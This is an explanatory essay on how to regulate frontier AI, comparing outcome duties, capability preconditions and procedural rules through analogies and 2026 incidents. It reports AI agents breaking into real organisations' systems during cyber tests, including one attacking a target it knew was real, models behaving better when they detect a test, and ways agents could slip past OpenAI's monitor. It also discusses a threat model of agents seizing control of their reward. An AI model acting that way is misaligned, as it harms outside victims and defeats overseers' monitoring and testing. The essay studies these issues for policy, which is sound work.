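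OpenAI's restraint also shows that a company's written promises are a poor guide to what it will do. Its escape clause would have let it cite competition as a reason to continue, but it paused anyway. Anthropic had built its reputation on the promise to pause. That same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but readers of the two policies would probably have expected Anthropic to pause and OpenAI to continue.

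### Who checks?

The companies do most of the checking themselves. The best outside evidence on OpenAI is Rein and Kaufman (2026), *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. One works for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, a safety group. For three weeks from 21 July, they tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

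*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a review of OpenAI's agent monitoring. The reviewers estimated that between 75% and 94% of the work done by agents running on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. They found gaps in coverage, including reinforcement learning training, which was not covered when the review began. They also found several ways an agent could in principle have avoided the monitor. They could not establish whether any agent had exploited a gap.

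OpenAI replied that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its live systems. METR has not evaluated that claim (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*). OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all research and staff use of its frontier models. The two researchers examined the system as it stood in July, so their work can't confirm the repairs, the wider coverage or the 35-second halt.

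Anthropic let METR (2026) run a similar exercise in March. It also revealed new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. Testing whether flaws undermine the company's published argument is more useful than only listing them. Neither exercise shows how well a monitor would work on an agent more capable than the ones its testers had in mind.

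More outside assessors are gaining access to AI companies. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff will work on OpenAI's premises under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of a pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give such people the same access as employees. The assessors can see far more than the public can, but OpenAI could decline to renew the arrangement.

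Governments can enforce some of these promises. California already requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will from January. But OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers released models, and internal use only in some cases. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. A regulator would therefore find it easier to act on a broken promise about a released model than on one about a training run, although the September incident happened in training.

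State officials have one other way to hold OpenAI accountable. When it restructured as a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it agree that its directors would consider only its mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, when making decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. The agreement restricts the directors' reasons for a decision but doesn't limit how much risk they can accept, so to prove a breach, an official would have to show what the directors were thinking.

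OpenAI has also proposed shared rules for all leading developers, so that none could use less careful rivals as an excuse. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model, so companies would need that ability before going further. This may be harder with newer models, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not yet proposed a pass mark.

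## How does each kind of rule change what companies do?

Companies tend to work on whatever a regulator measures or a court might make them pay for. An outcome duty lets them use what they know about their own product, but it changes little if nobody notices the harm or the company can't pay for it. A capability precondition makes them act before anyone gets hurt, though some will improve their test score rather than their product. Procedural duties can work where regulators can't measure results, but they turn into paperwork if nobody checks how well companies carry them out.

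### Conditions for choosing a rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three kinds of rule. Technology rules prescribe equipment or methods, performance rules prescribe a result, and management rules make a firm plan how it will control its own risks. A management rule is therefore a procedural duty. Which kind works best depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure results and how similar the firms are:

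| | Similar firms with stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Results are expensive to measure | Technology rules | Management rules |

Coglianese and Lazer treat a safety test that a product must pass as a performance rule, and most capability preconditions are tests of this kind. They say regulators can measure a proxy for the result if the two are closely correlated. A maximum halt time for AI agents would therefore be a good rule only if agents that halt faster do less harm.

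Meat processing shows when management rules make sense. Inspectors can't see bacteria, laboratories can test only a few samples, and meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told each plant to list its hazards, find the points in production where it could control them, set a limit for each point, and correct the process whenever a reading went over it. The department also set maximum levels of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so it combined management rules with performance rules.

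A regulator must also decide whether to make firms carry out their plans. Massachusetts made large users of toxic chemicals write a plan for using less, but did not make them follow it. Requiring only a plan can be enough if the plan reveals ways to save money. An AI developer that found a flaw letting thieves copy its model would probably fix it without being told to. It would have much less reason to delay a launch by two months to protect strangers, so a regulator would have to enforce any delay the plan called for.

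A firm that must carry out every measure in its own risk assessment has a reason to leave out expensive ones. To enforce the rule, the regulator therefore needs the underlying data, and staff who can tell whether the listed measures fit it.

### Management rules for general-purpose AI

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI calls for management rules because nobody can list everything people will do with it. Suppose a restaurant uses a language model to pass orders to the kitchen. A regulator could easily test how often it gets an order wrong. But if the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill a customer, and the regulator's test would not have covered that use. Developers can discover such uses more easily than regulators can, so Coglianese and Crum would require them to look for risks,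 act on what they find, and keep doing both after release.

This argument works well for risks that depend on what customers do, but less well for risks on the developer's own premises. An inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet, regardless of whether the model running on it writes recipes or contracts. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators can add specific rules where the best practice is obvious.

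Some evidence suggests that management rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer illnesses after juice makers had to adopt food-safety plans. Researchers could count the harm in both cases, but they have no such count for AI catastrophes, so a management rule that doesn't work could stay in force for years without anyone noticing.

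The main objection is that companies will write the required documents and change nothing. Coglianese and Crum concede that firms may just "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them. Regulators often lack the expertise to do that. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but government auditors reported in 2002 that most of the inspectors didn't know enough about microbes to judge the plants' plans. Private auditors could do the work instead, but they have a reason to be lenient if the firms they audit choose and pay them.

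### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* proposes that regulators start with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and replace them with more specific rules as they learn what works. In the meantime, regulators and outside experts would watch developers closely. The paper assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.

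Under a specific rule, a developer knows exactly when it has done enough, so it has little reason to do more. A developer governed by a principle gains from finding a better method, but has to guess how much safety the regulator will demand. As a result, cautious developers may spend too much on safety and bold ones too little.

Coglianese and Crum point out that a broad principle that is binding but can't be measured works much like liability after the fact, because a company finds out whether it complied only when somebody judges it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the close oversight that comes with it, which would be hard for a body as small as the European Commission's model evaluation unit to provide.

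Regulators can move from rules to principles as well as from principles to rules. US nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But those regulators initially knew more about the technology than the industry did, which is not true of AI regulators.

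### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. It required walls to keep out water that could cause damp or damage, and let builders choose how. Many then built houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got in behind the cladding, could not dry out, and rotted the wooden frames. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home.

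The goal of keeping walls dry was sensible, but councils and private certifiers approved new kinds of wall without good evidence that they would meet it. Leaks took years to show, and by then many building companies had closed. Owners sued the councils, which paid for a large share of the damage.

Peter May, a political scientist who studied the case, blamed weak accountability. Performance goals were not the only cause, because a specific rule also failed. In the late 1990s, a technical standard allowed builders to use untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. In 2004, New Zealand passed a new law that kept its performance goals but required licences for builders and accreditation for the authorities that approve their work.

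The danger is similar for AI when a failure shows up late. If a law requires only that a model be safe, a developer may sell an unsafe model for years before anyone can show that it is unsafe.

### Volkswagen's test results

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit. For many years regulators checked new models by running them on rollers in a laboratory at a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected this pattern and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road the controls did much less, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. When US authorities made the fraud public in September 2015, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

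*From Principles to Rules* cites the scandal as an extreme case of gaming specific rules. It was also a failure to enforce an outcome. The law limited pollution, but regulators mostly measured it under conditions the company could recognise. The European Union has since added road tests.

Some advanced AI models already behave better when they detect a test, without anyone writing software to make them cheat. A developer could therefore honestly report test results as misleading as Volkswagen's emissions figures.

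### Passing the test without the property

Rules that require a property can fail in the same way, because regulators have to measure the property. Suppose a model needs 60 points on a controllability test. A week of an engineer's work on making the model more controllable adds one point, while a week spent training it on questions like those in the test adds three points but does nothing for its behaviour elsewhere. The developer can pass after 60 weeks of useful work or 20 weeks of test preparation, and a developer in a hurry will choose the preparation.

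A regulator can change this by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. If a week of preparation then adds only half a point, passing through test preparation alone takes 120 weeks, and the useful work becomes the faster way to pass. But the regulator has to keep paying for new questions and make sure they still measure control.

Companies can also comply with an interpretability rule without making their decisions understandable. If a law required banks to use loan scorecards that a person can read, a bank might publish a scorecard with five simple entries, one of which is an "affordability index" that a neural network calculates. Anyone could see how many points the index is worth, but not why an applicant's index is low. The bank might have built a model that people could understand if the law had required it to predict correctly how a change in an applicant's file would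 alter the decision.

Coglianese and Crum expect similar behaviour if regulators only require companies to publish test results. Some companies might falsify the results, and others might find ways to score well while doing less about the real problems.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Liability rules require safe outcomes, and courts enforce them after harm occurs. They have an advantage over regulation because a company that must pay for damage will use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent it. The regulator doesn't have to know whether a failure will come from the data, the training or the hardware.

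In 1984 the Harvard economist Steven Shavell described two conditions in which liability deters too weakly. The injured party may never sue, perhaps because nobody can tell who caused the harm, or the company may not have enough money to pay. A court can't collect more than the company has, so damage beyond that amount costs the company nothing extra.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $100 million would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000.

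| | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $500 million | $50 million | $450 million |
| The developer | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |

For society, the safeguard is clearly worth its $100 million cost, but a developer that cares only about its own money won't buy it to save $18 million. The developer would need assets of about $111 billion before the safeguard paid for itself, or twice that if victims had only an even chance of winning in court. A high share price doesn't help much, because it would probably collapse after the disaster, when victims needed the money.

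Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem of limited assets, since an insurer that had to cover the full $500 billion would charge less for a model with the safeguard. But few insurers would accept a risk of that size, so in practice the law would have to require less cover. A precondition avoids the problem by requiring the safeguard before release, but the regulator then has to know which safeguard to require.

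### Three rules applied to the 2026 intrusions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January. An outside company had built the tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. The models also ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

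In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise.

Here is how three imaginary rules would apply:

| | Outcome duty | Capability precondition | Procedural duty |
|---|---|---|---|
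| Rule | A developer's models must not enter other people's systems without permission | Nobody may test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off unless the model is cut off from the internet | Developers must check the connection before each test, monitor the test and report intrusions |
| Breach | Each intrusion | The open connection | A missing check, an unmonitored test or a late report |
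| When it arises | When a model gets in | When the test starts | Before, during or after the test, depending on the step |
| Evidence | Records that link the intrusion to the model | A test of the connection | Checklists, logs and dates |
| Remedy | Compensation, repairs and a penalty | A halt to testing until the connection is closed | An order to correct the procedure, and a penalty |

*The outcome duty* is the simplest to state, but the victims could hardly have enforced it. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The best evidence was in Anthropic's own files. Anthropic began searching them only after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts. A law that only punished intrusions would give companies a good reason not to search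 their files. Legislators could offset this by requiring searches or by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves.

*The precondition* would have been broken first, before a model touched anyone's system, and it is also the easiest to check. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in only six, so an inspector who read 2,995 random runs would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. Checking the connection would have revealed the problem without reading any runs. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem.

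An inspector could also apply the connection rule without deciding what the model was thinking, a question on which Anthropic has changed its view. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, it revised this account, and it now thinks Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real and pursued its task recklessly.

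But a rule about connections covers only one cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a rule to prevent this would have to cover the model's own behaviour, such as by requiring it to stop when its target turns out to be real.

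Such a rule would be much harder to test. An internal Anthropic model stopped during a test when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran parts of the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

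The effect of *the procedural duty* would depend on its wording. Both companies believed the tests had no internet access, and the models were told the same. If the law had required only a written risk assessment, Anthropic could have filed one that repeated the mistake. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner, so a duty to take those steps would have been more useful.

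A rule requiring companies to monitor their models would also need to set a standard for the monitors. Anthropic later found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

Reporting deadlines would have come too late to prevent anything. Anthropic acted quickly once it found the first three incidents on 24 July. It told the outside tester and began notifying the victims on 27 July, and published its account three days later. But the earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate, so the prospect of an outside review helped before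 the review began.

### When nobody can meet the requirement

Suppose a law requires developers to show, before release, that they can control any system more capable than its own engineers. If nobody knows how to do this, the law effectively bans such systems. An outcome duty would let a developer release the system and pay for any harm. But in the earlier example, the developer would risk at most $20 billion of a $500 billion loss, so 96% of the loss would fall on other people. If the system killed everyone, no one could enforce the duty.

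Two proposals apply this reasoning to the most capable AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

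The statement works like a capability precondition, but it sets no test for a developer to pass. Somebody would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus. The prohibition also covers development, so nobody could build the system to gather evidence about it, and the evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems, which may not behave like the prohibited one.

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a narrower proposal in *Science* in 2024. It concerns agents trained to plan over long periods to earn as much reward as possible. They argue that a capable enough agent would have a reason to take control of its reward and stop people from interfering. Testing would not settle whether an agent is safe, because it could behave well if it recognised the test, and giving it a realistic chance to misbehave would itself be dangerous.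 They conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Inspectors would then check measurable things, such as computing power, instead of an agent's intentions.

The intrusions partly support this view of testing. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and its simulations could not show how the models treat real targets. But it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, so the incidents don't confirm the prediction about motives. They also show how hard it would be to define "planning over a long period" in law, since the test runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts.

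One objection to both proposals is that a ban would lead to avoidable deaths if the technology would have been safe. Suppose superintelligent AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A five-year delay would then mean five million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 1,600, even without counting future generations. The number of deaths might be smaller, because neither proposal would ban AI built for narrower medical work. But the delay won't lower the risk if nobody uses the time to learn how to control these systems.

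A more practical objection is that if one country bans such systems, competitors elsewhere can keep developing them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. A national duty to produce safe outcomes has the same weakness, since the country's courts may have no power over a foreign developer, but a ban puts the companies that obey it at a much greater disadvantage. Both proposals would therefore work far better with an international agreement.

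Governments may also relax a rule that nobody can meet. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut some emissions by about 90% within five years, although the carmakers did not yet have the technology. The government postponed the deadline several times, and the full limits on carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel took effect only around 1981. Even so, the law helped put catalytic converters into most new American cars from 1975. Its limits and dates were numbers, so anyone could see how far the government had retreated. But if a regulator began to accept weaker evidence that an AI system was "controllable", the wording of the law would stay the same and the public might never find out.
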